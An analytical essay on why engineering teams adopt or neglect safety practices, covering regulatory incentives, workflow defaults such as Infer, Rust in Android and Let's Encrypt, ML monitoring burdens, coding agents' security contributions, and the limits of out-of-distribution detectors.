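Suppose a regulator inspects one company in 20 each year and fines it $1 million if it has no test report. Having a report then saves a company an average of $50,000 a year. The company could spend $30,000 on a safeguard that works and report the results, or pay a consultant $5,000 for a report on a superficial test. If the inspector accepts either, the superficial test is cheaper, and the fine gives the company no reason to prevent the failure itself. A company might arrange a red-teaming exercise for show for the same reason.

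Developers' motives may also matter. In *Software security in practice*, Assal, Morkonda and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers about why they did or didn't attend to security. Using a psychological theory of motivation, they argue that people who act only to satisfy a regulation or keep a client will probably achieve less than those who think security is important in itself. This fitted their interpretation of what participants said about their teams, but they did not test the resulting code. Outside pressure can still do some good. In the password experiments, a plain request for security more than tripled the number of secure first versions, although several freelancers responded with something that only looked secure.

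Many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed suggest that companies start preparing for a law before it takes effect, by creating specialist posts, setting aside money and writing internal policies. Practitioners also use the prospect of regulation to win arguments with managers, particularly in companies that already have a legal department. A team that could not get money for testing on ethical grounds may get it by pointing to a future fine.

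This evidence is weaker than it looks because Edelman found companies using posts, policies and committees as a substitute for change. These measures could be the beginning of real capacity or the whole of the response, and it is hard to tell which from an interview about a company's new AI committee. Stronger evidence would be that companies had delayed a launch, retrained a model or withdrawn a feature because of what the new staff discovered.

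Still, the posts are probably necessary, because a company with nobody who can test a model will struggle to obey even a well-written rule. Whether they are enough depends partly on what regulators ask to see. Deng and colleagues recommend requiring companies to justify their tradeoffs and show what they did about the risks they found. An inspector could then ask which failures a test revealed and what changed as a result, which would be hard to answer from a superficial report. Inspectors would need enough technical knowledge to judge the answers, and governments would have to pay for that expertise.

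## Tooling and defaults: whether a safeguard comes with the tools engineers already use

Engineers may know a safety technique, be able to apply it and have good reason to, but still not use it if they have to find the software and remember to run it. In January 2018, engineers at Google could check their Java code with FindBugs, a free static analysis tool, by typing a command, but few did, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. Most of the company's engineers still used static analysis every day, because other tools posted their results on the page where engineers reviewed each other's code.

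FindBugs was outside the workflow, the steps that engineers already go through to get a change into a product. A check inside the workflow may be optional, so that engineers have to switch it on, or a default, which runs unless somebody switches it off. Software security has several before-and-after records of safeguards being added to the workflow or made a default. Most come from the organisations that made the change, which had reason to present it favourably.

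### Warnings that arrive during code review

Facebook's Infer is a static analysis tool that looks for faults such as crashes and memory errors. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes how the company first ran it every night over its whole Android codebase. The Infer team went through the list of errors and assigned 20 to 30 to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms.

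The team then set Infer to run whenever a developer submitted a change for code review, where a colleague has to approve it before it is added to the codebase. Infer posted its warnings as comments on the change, and developers fixed more than 70% of the errors it reported. Facebook had earlier announced a figure of around 80%.

The analysis and its false alarm rate were the same as before, so better accuracy can't explain the difference. Facebook's developers gave two other explanations. A warning about old code interrupts their current work and makes them recall a problem they may not have thought about for months. It may also reach the wrong person, because whoever wrote the code has left. At code review, the person who gets the warning has usually just written the line. Infer has to be quick for this to work, so it analyses only the change, which takes about 15 minutes on average, while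 analysing a whole app can take more than an hour.

However, the nightly list covered code that people were already using, while at code review Infer normally reports only errors that the change introduces. Errors that survive testing and release tend to be less important. When Google surveyed its engineers about a similar tool, they considered 74% of the errors flagged during compilation to be real problems, but only 21% of those flagged in code already checked in. So part of the improvement at Facebook probably came from showing developers more important errors.

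Google's experience suggests that moving warnings into code review is not enough to get engineers to act on them. In 2006 it began running FindBugs every night and listing the results on a web page that few engineers visited. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Google then added FindBugs to code review, but engineers lost confidence in it because it raised too many warnings they saw no reason to act on. They could also choose their own settings, so two engineers might see different results for the same code. Google dropped it in 2011.

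Tricorder, a later system that was successful, had stricter rules. Settings applied to a whole project, and each warning had "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for a check went above 10%, the team switched the check off until its author improved it. By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, compared with 250 clicks on "Not useful".

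The clicks also helped the team find bad wording. About once a week, somebody complained that one warning about a text-formatting function was wrong. The warning was right every time, but engineers did not realise that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The team added this to the message and the complaints stopped.

Usability partly explains why Google's engineers used static analysis, but there was also some compulsion. Managers generally did not require engineers to use it, but reviewers usually withheld approval until the author had dealt with every comment, including the automated ones. Google had found that engineers ignored compiler warnings, so it made the compiler reject code that failed its most reliable checks. Before switching on such a check, the team behind it prepared corrections for every existing error of that kind in the company's code. Among developers who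 received these corrections and answered a survey, 57% were happy to get them and 2% objected. They might have been less happy if they had had to find and fix the errors themselves.

Long lists of warnings can still suit people whose job includes reading them. Facebook's security engineers use another tool, Zoncolan, to search the entire codebase as well as new changes, and it detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs. A frontier lab with a dedicated safety team could use a tool this way, but a start-up with two engineers probably couldn't.

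### Android's move to safer languages

Static analysis still leaves developers to fix the errors it finds. Android's developers have prevented many errors by writing new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. C and C++ allow memory errors such as writing past the end of reserved memory. Rust gives programmers similar control over the computer, but its compiler rejects many memory errors, and a Rust program normally stops rather than write outside the reserved memory.

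The Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, when memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. By 2024 the share was 24%, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), and in 2025 it fell below 20% for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall simply because other kinds of vulnerability became more common.

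Most of Android's code was still in the older languages in 2024. The number could fall anyway because people gradually find and fix the errors in old code. If a vulnerability lasts λ years on average, and people are equally likely to find it in any year, the fraction remaining after t years is

e^(−t/λ).

Google's simulation of a codebase like Android's assumed that vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average. After five years, e^(−2), or about 14%, of the original vulnerabilities would remain, so new code would have 7.4 times as many per line as five-year-old code. Using lifetimes from a study of open-source software, the ratio is 3.4. On either estimate, most of the danger is in new code, and a team can greatly reduce it without rewriting the older code.

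Google still allows C++, and its Android developers added about as much new C++ as Rust in 2024. But once a team has chosen Rust for a component, the compiler automatically checks every change. These strict checks do not seem to slow developers down. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

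Google compared changes of similar size made by overlapping groups of developers. This makes the comparison fairer, although teams may have chosen Rust for easier components. Google also had to pay for training and for software to connect Rust with the older code. A small company might not recover those costs as quickly.

Rust's protection has gaps, because about 4% of the Rust code in Android is in sections marked "unsafe", where developers can do things that the compiler can't fully check. In 2025 the Android team found a memory error in such code, in software for decoding images, and fixed it before release. Attackers could not have exploited the error on most devices, because Android's default memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, would have turned the attack into a crash. The image software's developers got this second protection without adding it themselves.

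### Free certificates for websites

Web encryption shows what can happen when a safeguard becomes free and automatic. HTTPS encrypts web traffic so that people on the same network can't read or alter pages. To offer it, a website needs a certificate from an authority that has checked who controls the site's address. Ten years ago, site owners had to buy and install a certificate, which EFF, a digital rights group, describes as the one big obstacle.

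Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, issues free certificates. A program on the website's server requests a certificate and proves that it controls the address, for instance by publishing a file with contents that Let's Encrypt specifies. The program can then install and renew the certificate. At first, site owners typically had to add such a program themselves, such as EFF's popular Certbot. Willison (2025) quotes Let's Encrypt as reporting that its protocol is now built into software throughout the server ecosystem, which means many site owners don't have to add anything.

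ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, measures its success by the share of Firefox users' connections that are encrypted. Worldwide, this share rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and has stayed there since. In the United States it is close to 95%. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) gives the share as 39% when Let's Encrypt began, so some of the rise probably came earlier. Aas also acknowledges that Let's Encrypt can't take all the credit.

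The certificates became free and automatic at the same time, so these figures can't separate the effect of cost from that of usability. Browser makers also applied pressure. From July 2018, Chrome marked every unencrypted page "Not secure", which gave even site owners who cared little about encryption a reason to switch. Free certificates probably made this pressure easier to justify, because a small site could remove the label without paying.

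### Why monitoring a model takes so much work

Monitoring a machine learning model still takes manual work, as certificates once did. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Seventy-seven per cent said they monitored their systems. Forty-seven per cent mainly used automated methods, while 19% monitored by hand, partly because the tools were complex or did not suit their application. The researchers recruited many participants through LinkedIn messages, and people interested in monitoring were probably more likely to reply, so these figures may be too high for practitioners in general.

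Naveed and colleagues asked participants who monitored their systems what made monitoring difficult. Only 34% of the sample, or about 31 people, answered. Of the difficulties they described, 40% concerned added work and cost, 31% setup and configuration, and 21% connecting the monitoring to the rest of the system. Participants had to learn the tools, adapt them to their own systems and decide what to measure. One said small systems lacked tools that worked without elaborate setup, and another had trouble with noisy alerts and overwhelming dashboards.

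Alert thresholds are hard to set because a team has to trade false alarms against missed problems. Many teams monitor for drift, a change in a model's inputs compared with its training data. If a team tests 40 inputs once a day and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team will get an average of two false alarms a day. Lowering the chance to 1% reduces that to about two every five days, but the team will also miss more small, real changes.

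People who get false alarms every day may stop reading the alerts, and participants described this kind of alert fatigue. Google had a central team to switch off a noisy check and get it improved. Two-thirds of the people in this survey worked in teams of ten or fewer, where the engineer who is tired of the alerts may also have to adjust them.

In a study by Naveed and colleagues, participants often monitored response time and computing resources, which general-purpose tools such as Prometheus and Grafana can measure for almost any program. They monitored fairness much less often, and it requires specialised software and information about the people affected. Engineers may use whatever their existing tools provide, or they may have more incentive to monitor speed because customers notice a slow product sooner than an unfair one. The study did not have enough data to tell whether lack of awareness,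 immature tools or cost explained why known methods went unused. When asked what monitoring software should do better, participants most often said it should set up and deploy the monitors automatically.

### From a research paper to a default

A technique often begins as code published with a paper. Someone may turn the code into a maintained library, and a company may build it into a serving platform, software that runs trained models and answers requests to them. Eventually the company may switch it on for everyone. The table shows how much work each stage would leave for an engineer who wants to detect drift.

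| Form of the technique | What the engineer still has to do |
|---|---|
| Code from a paper | Get it working, maintain it, supply reference data, connect it to live inputs, set thresholds and respond to alerts |
| Maintained library | Supply reference data, connect it to live inputs, set thresholds and respond to alerts |
| Option on a serving platform | Switch it on, supply reference data, set thresholds and respond to alerts |
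| Default on a serving platform | Respond to alerts |

Infer grew out of academic research on separation logic, a mathematical way of reasoning about computer memory. The research led to a start-up, Monoidics, which Facebook bought in 2013. Facebook made Infer part of code review and released its source code in 2015. Amazon, Spotify and Mozilla then used it too.

Infer's developers at Facebook sometimes had to give up research goals to make the tool useful. In 2016 they were working on a way to prove that a program had no data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one changes it. A complete proof would probably have made a more impressive paper, but they planned to launch it about a year later, and engineers restructuring Facebook's Android app needed help sooner. The team instead built a faster tool that reported likely races without proving that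 there were no others.

Drift detection seems to be available most often only as a library or as an option that somebody has to configure. Participants in the monitoring survey named tools including two libraries, Evidently AI and Alibi Detect, and scripts that their teams wrote. A platform can measure response time without any information about what a model does, but to detect drift it needs a sample of normal data. Setting a sensible threshold also requires somebody to know how serious a missed change would be. The same threshold could give one team constant false alarms and fail to warn another.

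A safeguard can become a default more easily when one setting suits almost everybody. One example is safetensors, a file format for models that a developer recommended in an interview for *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Some older formats can contain hidden code that runs when somebody loads the model. A safetensors file stores only the model's numbers and some descriptive text, so loading it can't run such code. Unlike a drift detector, the format needs no threshold and raises no alerts. Since 2023, the most popular library from Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models, has saved models in this format by default.

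### Safeguards that come with somebody else's model

Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 downstream developers and surveyed 86 about how they handle safety. Eight of the interviewees relied on the companies that supplied their models to follow good safety practice. Fourteen tested their model's safety themselves, one of them by picking a few questions at random, and seven filtered the model's inputs or outputs. Only five described looking up information about a model's risks before using it.

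Several difficulties came from what the suppliers did not reveal. In the survey, 87% agreed that understanding how a model worked was a challenge. Without that understanding, it is hard to trace unexpected behaviour to a cause. Poor documentation was one of the two highest-scoring challenges. One interviewee said that published test results often did not match the tasks and subjects that mattered to their project. Developers could clean the data they added to a model but not the data its makers had used, which they could only read about if the makers had described it.

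Many of these developers still had more access to their models than customers of a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's servers. Thirteen of the 18 came from Hugging Face, where developers can download many models and retrain them. One interviewee's team, which was building speech recognition for children in rural areas, worked with local organisations to collect recordings of a wider range of accents and retrained the model on them. Customers of a hosted model can retrain it only if the supplier offers that option, and they may not be able to see the model's probabilities.

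In return, the customer gets safeguards without having to choose or install them. The supplier can train the model to refuse some requests and run filters on its servers that check every request and answer. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service filtered hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content by default, so even developers who had never heard of the filters used them. Customers could adjust the filters but needed Microsoft's approval to switch them off completely, and every customer benefited when Microsoft improved them.

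Some safety techniques may reach small companies mainly through hosted models, where the supplier rather than the company adopts the technique and acts on its results. Surveys of developers can miss this, because a developer who did not install a filter may not report having one.

A supplier's filter has to suit thousands of products, so it targets harms that most of them share. It might block a doctor's description of a stab wound, yet let through a wrong drug dose because the sentence isn't offensive. Only the developer of the medical product knows to check the dose. The eight interviewees who relied on suppliers may have been right to do so for general harms, but they still needed their own checks for mistakes specific to their products.

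Developers who download a model and run it themselves get whatever refusals its makers trained into it, but not the filters on the makers' servers. They have to add their own filters, as one interviewee did with Llama Guard, a free model that labels text as safe or unsafe.

### Coding agents as a new kind of default

AI coding agents now write much of the code in new software, so what they do without being asked can have the same effect as a default. An agent that writes secure password storage unprompted protects users even when the developer never thought about it, while an agent that doesn't may repeat the same weakness in thousands of products.

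For *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes that five AI agents proposed to popular open-source projects. They searched the titles and descriptions for words such as "password" and "vulnerability", then read the 2,598 matches and confirmed that 1,293, or about 4% of all the changes, were mainly about security. Most often, the agents strengthened security indirectly by adding tests or documentation, adjusting settings or improving error handling.

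These figures do not show whether agents add security measures without being asked. Of the five agents, only Devin can select its own tasks. Copilot works on issues that a project's maintainers assign to it, so its security changes were mostly requested, and developers give tasks directly to Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. The count also leaves out security measures within other work. If an agent built a login page and the change was mainly about letting people log in, it would not be counted, whether the agent stored the passwords securely or as readable text.

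Siddiq and colleagues also found that 634 of 4,306 changes that people had proposed, or about 15%, were security changes. They drew all 4,306 from projects where agents had already proposed security work. Such projects probably have more security work to do than most, so the 15% is not good evidence that people attend to security far more than agents do.

A better test would repeat Naiakshina and colleagues' password experiment with agents instead of freelancers. Researchers could give agents the same programming task with and without a request for secure storage, then inspect the code. If agents respond to the request as strongly as the freelancers did, a team could get much of the benefit by adding that request to the standing instructions its agent reads before every task.

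Agents may also make some older tools more useful. Facebook's developers ignored the nightly list of errors partly because switching between problems took effort. An agent could work through such a list overnight, but somebody would usually still have to review its corrections. In Siddiq and colleagues' sample, maintainers rejected 38.5% of the agents' security changes that they had decided on (435 of 1,130). They took longer to decide on security changes than on the agents' other changes, and accepted them less often. Rejection was more closely linked to complicated changes and long descriptions than to the security topic itself, so agents might get more of their corrections accepted by keeping them small.

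## Out-of-distribution detection

The South Korean hospital could use patients' ages to keep children's X-rays away from its adult program. Many systems can't use such a simple rule, because nobody can list everything that customers might photograph or type. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant for these systems, and engineers can download free software for it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on aircraft that land by camera, cites one such library, PyTorch-OOD. So a lack of code probably isn't the main reason engineers leave the technique out. They may not understand it, or they may have correctly judged that it wouldn't help them.

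### How a detector decides

An OOD detector calculates a score s(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold τ. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more familiar input, so the detector flags x when s(x) < τ.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016. A classifier gives each class c a probability p(c | x), and the score is the highest of them:

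s(x) = max_c p(c | x).

If a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and splits the rest between "truck" and "airplane", the score is 0.98. If it gives the three classes 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the score is 0.40, and a threshold of 0.7 would flag the image as out-of-distribution.

The energy score uses the logits z_1, …, z_K, the raw numbers that the classifier converts into probabilities:

s(x) = log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

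The energy is the negative of this score. Converting logits to probabilities loses information that the score keeps. For example, logits of 6, 1 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, −3 and −3, with a maximum of about 0.99. But their scores are about 6.0 and 2.0, so a detector can treat the two inputs differently.

Mahalanobis distance uses the features h(x), the activity of the network's last layer before the output. An engineer calculates the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class:

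s(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training examples vary a lot. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 4 and 1. A deviation of 4 units adds 1 to the squared distance if it is in the first feature and 16 if it is in the second.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

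AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector in use must have one. Researchers therefore also report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar inputs a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. A detector can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, using nine kinds of anomaly. For one kind, the detector with the lower false-alarm rate had the worse AUROC.

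Engineers usually can't set a threshold this way themselves, because they would need examples of the unfamiliar inputs in advance. With only familiar data, they can choose how many false alarms to accept, but they can't know how many real cases they will catch. The method for robots in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits only false alarms, on the grounds that frequent ones make a system impractical. It does not guarantee that failures will be caught.

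### Why most alerts can be false

A detector that looks good in a paper can be nearly useless when out-of-distribution inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs a day and 500 of them (0.5%) are out-of-distribution. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 30% false-alarm rate catches 475 of the 500. It also flags 29,850 of the 99,500 familiar inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are correct.

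In general, if a share π of inputs is OOD, the detector catches a share d of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alerts that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this formula to the same 100,000 inputs, with invented detection and false-alarm rates.

| Detection | False-alarm rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
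| 95% | 30% | 475 | 29,850 | 1.6% |
| 60% | 1% | 300 | 995 | 23% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 475 | about 100 | 83% |

An engineer who installed the detector in the top row would have to decide how to handle 30,325 alerts a day. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take about 253 hours, or 32 people working eight-hour days. The system could refuse to answer flagged inputs, but then it would turn away almost a third of its ordinary customers. The engineer could also record the alerts, which is easy but protects nobody unless someone reads them.

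A stricter threshold would reduce the workload but miss more real cases. For more than half of the alerts to be right at 95% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to stay below about 0.48%, even as inputs change over time. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector as unusable in production if its false-alarm rate silently doubles, because somebody has to pay for reviewing every flagged input.

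False alarms made developers ignore static analysis, and they also tire people who monitor models. Developers could check a warning against the code, but a reviewer may not be able to tell from an image why a detector flagged it or whether the model's answer is wrong.

### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores would not solve the underlying problem, which is that the methods measure the wrong thing. An engineer wants to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. The maximum probability instead measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its classes to choose, and Mahalanobis distance measures whether the input's features are unusual. An input from a different source can still produce ordinary features and a confident answer,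 because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart.

They demonstrated this with a classifier trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which was right about 95% of the time. They tested whether a detector could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. A classifier can distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, and this classifier's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. A detector using Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

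A detector could fail like this because the features don't contain the information needed or because the score uses it badly. To find out which, Li and colleagues took four models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each set of unfamiliar images, they trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector doesn't have the unfamiliar examples, so the oracle should do better than any detector that uses the same features. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not clearly separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

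Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible. That is a little too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier, which can draw only a flat boundary, and a more flexible classifier might separate more of the images. But a detector trained without unfamiliar examples is unlikely to find a complicated boundary that the oracle missed.

The scores also used the available information badly. When the researchers kept only the combinations of features most useful for a given set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed those images to choose the combinations, and in one model, the combinations that helped with one set made detection worse on two others.

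Scores based on confidence fail for different reasons. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier may be unsure which label to give a familiar image. When the researchers tried to separate such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The classifier was also as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as it was about familiar images.

Across 14 ImageNet models, detectors using confidence-based scores missed on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. If 500 of 100,000 inputs were unfamiliar, such a detector would catch fewer than 200 of them and raise 4,975 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its alerts would be correct.

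### Why the usual repairs fall short

Larger models trained on more varied data learn more features, and Li and colleagues agree that this helps. But progress on the hardest images was slow. Even for the largest model they tested, trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC was still below 0.95 on one hard set, and the real detectors did worse.

Outlier exposure is a more direct fix, in which engineers add unrelated images to the training data and train the model to give every class the same probability on them. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved detection on most sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy on familiar objects in altered images, such as noisy ones, by more than 10%. That is a drawback for engineers, who would usually want the model to recognise a slightly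 blurred truck rather than become unsure about it.

Another option is to add a class for "anything else". The researchers trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters or mice. So an extra class can work when engineers know roughly what will turn up, but may fail on inputs they didn't anticipate.

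Engineers could also train a model to estimate how probable each input is under the training data, instead of using a classifier. Li and colleagues show why this can fail with a one-dimensional example. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow the same distribution centred on 2. The best model of the familiar data is centred on 0, so it assigns −2 and 2 the same low probability. But if both kinds of input are equally common, −2 is almost certainly familiar and 2 is probably unfamiliar. A detector that scored larger numbers as more likely to be unfamiliar would do better, but an engineer would have to know that unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger.

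The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) similarly says that a system can detect new kinds of object only if it has learned features that distinguish them from known ones.

Some bad results come from faulty tests instead of weak detectors. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, which is much worse than guessing. The model and detector had both learned from memos, the class that was supposed to be unfamiliar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. But when he checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data for this mistake, he got only one warning, on a pair he already expected to be hard. Even in corrected tests, a classifier that had learned from unfamiliar examples did better than the detectors that hadn't. This error therefore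 doesn't fully explain what Li and colleagues found.

### Where detection works

The argument is strongest when unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones and nobody knows what to expect. Screening out irrelevant medical images is much easier. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the medical AI company VUNO trained two programs to separate ordinary colour photographs of the retina from other images, including brain scans, skin photographs and some other kinds of retinal image.

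One program was a standard neural network. The other used 39 simple measurements, such as how circular the bright area was and whether the corners were dark. Both had an AUROC of 1.000. At the lowest resolution, the simpler program was right on 99.9% of the images in a separate test set and took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor.

VUNO's test was easier than it sounds, because the company also lists two of the four datasets in the separate test among its training data. A program trained on skin photographs should easily reject other skin photographs. But even without this overlap the task is easy, since almost anyone can tell an image of a retina from one of a knee. A detector with the 0.1% false-alarm rate in the table's bottom row would be useful, and a program like this might plausibly achieve that rate.

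This success is consistent with Li and colleagues' claims, because VUNO trained the programs on labelled examples of unsuitable images. The programs therefore work much like the "anything else" class, which is effective when the examples are representative. Engineers who can collect such examples can build an ordinary classifier for the mistakes they expect, so they don't need a general detector of unfamiliar inputs.

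Broadly trained models may make detection less work. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review detection in vehicles, robots and similar machines. They describe work with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, which could pick out unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones with over 90% accuracy. It needed only the names of the unfamiliar classes, though an engineer would still have to think of them.

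### Vehicles and robots

A self-driving car can't wait for somebody to review an alert. According to Hodge and colleagues, a detector in an autonomous system may call for a human operator or switch to a safe fallback with reduced performance. Over time, engineers may also retrain the model in response to the alerts. A single alarm for "unfamiliar" isn't enough, because a blurred road sign and a sign the car has never encountered may need different responses.

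A false alarm can also be dangerous or expensive here. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms cause needless shutdowns. If a car's camera takes ten pictures a second and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 360 false alarms an hour. Designers would have to combine evidence over time before letting the car brake.

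Hodge and colleagues recommend writing acceptable false-alarm and detection rates into the system's requirements, rather than asking for "a robust OOD detector". They also criticise researchers who treat OOD inputs as unsafe and familiar ones as safe. They consider detection vital for autonomous systems because a safety case covers only the conditions its designers assumed, and someone needs to know when the system is operating outside them. But detecting OOD inputs that closely resemble the training data remains an open problem.

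### How training changes detection

Engineers have to choose a detector, and the best choice depends on how they trained their model. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers that shared an architecture and were trained on ImageNet, but with different methods. They used eight sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from close relatives of the training classes to handwritten digits.

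Among the less accurate classifiers, higher accuracy went with better detection. Above about 76%, the accuracy of the standard model, detection got very slightly worse on average as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.08), but it declined much more for some detectors than for others. Training methods that blend images, for example, can improve accuracy while making familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. How well a particular detector suited a particular model accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of detector or model alone.

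Detectors also differ in what they are good at. Krumpl and colleagues found that the maximum probability separates a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones on familiar images with an AUROC of about 0.85. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 0.50 on that task, no better than guessing. But GRAM separated unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.68 for the maximum probability. The right score for an engineer therefore depends on whether the goal is to catch wrong answers or unfamiliar inputs.

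Confidence-based scores conflate uncertainty about the label with unfamiliarity, but GRAM's results suggest that a score can separate the two. Such a score still can't use information that the classifier never learned.

Krumpl and colleagues advise engineers with standard models to use the detectors that rank highest on established benchmarks. For models with more elaborate training, they recommend using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or testing detectors on the engineer's own model. This advice is sensible but can be hard to follow, because a downstream developer may not know how the supplier trained the model.

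Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, try to automate the choice of detector. They measure how tightly a model's training examples cluster by class and use those measurements to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors, without any unfamiliar data. They developed the method on one architecture and tested it on another. The shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best available detector than the strongest single detector did.

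This partly answers the objection that engineers need unfamiliar data to choose well. However, the researchers judged each shortlist by its best member, and an engineer wouldn't know which member that was. Even the best available detector may be too poor to use.

### What practitioners do instead

*Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 30 people with experience of machine learning systems about problems in production. Each could pick up to five from a list. Nineteen chose silent failure, where a model gives wrong answers without an error message. Seventeen chose out-of-distribution data, which tied for second with lack of transparency.

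Respondents most often learned of faults from user feedback, which 19 of them mentioned. Sixteen used monitoring tools, and seven learned of faults from system crashes. Users can often tell when a translation is nonsense or a product photo has the wrong label, but they are less likely to notice a silent failure in a medical or financial system that they use to get answers they couldn't work out themselves.

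21 respondents considered retraining an appropriate response when a model starts to behave abnormally, and 17 chose system alerts. Retraining can help if the inputs have changed permanently, for instance because a hospital has bought a new scanner, but it doesn't help with a single unusual image when it arrives.

These 30 people were recruited through LinkedIn, Reddit, mailing lists and personal contacts, and 85 had agreed to take part, so the counts are a rough guide at most. The survey also grouped OOD data with "training-serving skew", a general mismatch between training data and live data, so some of the 17 may have been thinking of gradual changes, which engineers can look for in batches of inputs without judging each one.

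Monitoring batches for drift also produces false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that one common measure, the population stability index, raised false alarms on nearly all of 30 days when batches had fewer than 200 samples. Other tests raised fewer false alarms, but one of them also barely responded to a large change.

There are signs that lack of knowledge is a barrier. "Out-of-distribution data" was among the terms that Abdelkader and colleagues' respondents found hardest to understand and communicate. When the researchers presented a proposed set of safeguards that included OOD detection, 24 of the 30 respondents agreed that this part was effective. But they judged it from a worked example rather than by running it on their own data, so they hadn't dealt with any false alarms. One respondent worried about the effort of setting up the safeguards for each model.

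Some large companies do use these methods. Bayan Bruss, who leads AI research at the bank Capital One and co-wrote the paper with Li, told Software Engineering Daily in 2024 that production systems often have a separate method for each kind of change in the data. He said that running several on the same problem would cost more and slow the system down. He also said that teams often learn of a missed case from a later system or from a person who notices a change.

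### How much of the non-adoption is justified

Nobody has surveyed engineers who tried an OOD detector and gave it up, so whether they were right to do so is a matter of judgement. I expect most engineers who don't use general-purpose detectors are right not to when unfamiliar inputs are rare, look much like familiar ones and can't be predicted. Training engineers or giving them better software wouldn't supply features the model never learned or make unfamiliar inputs more common.

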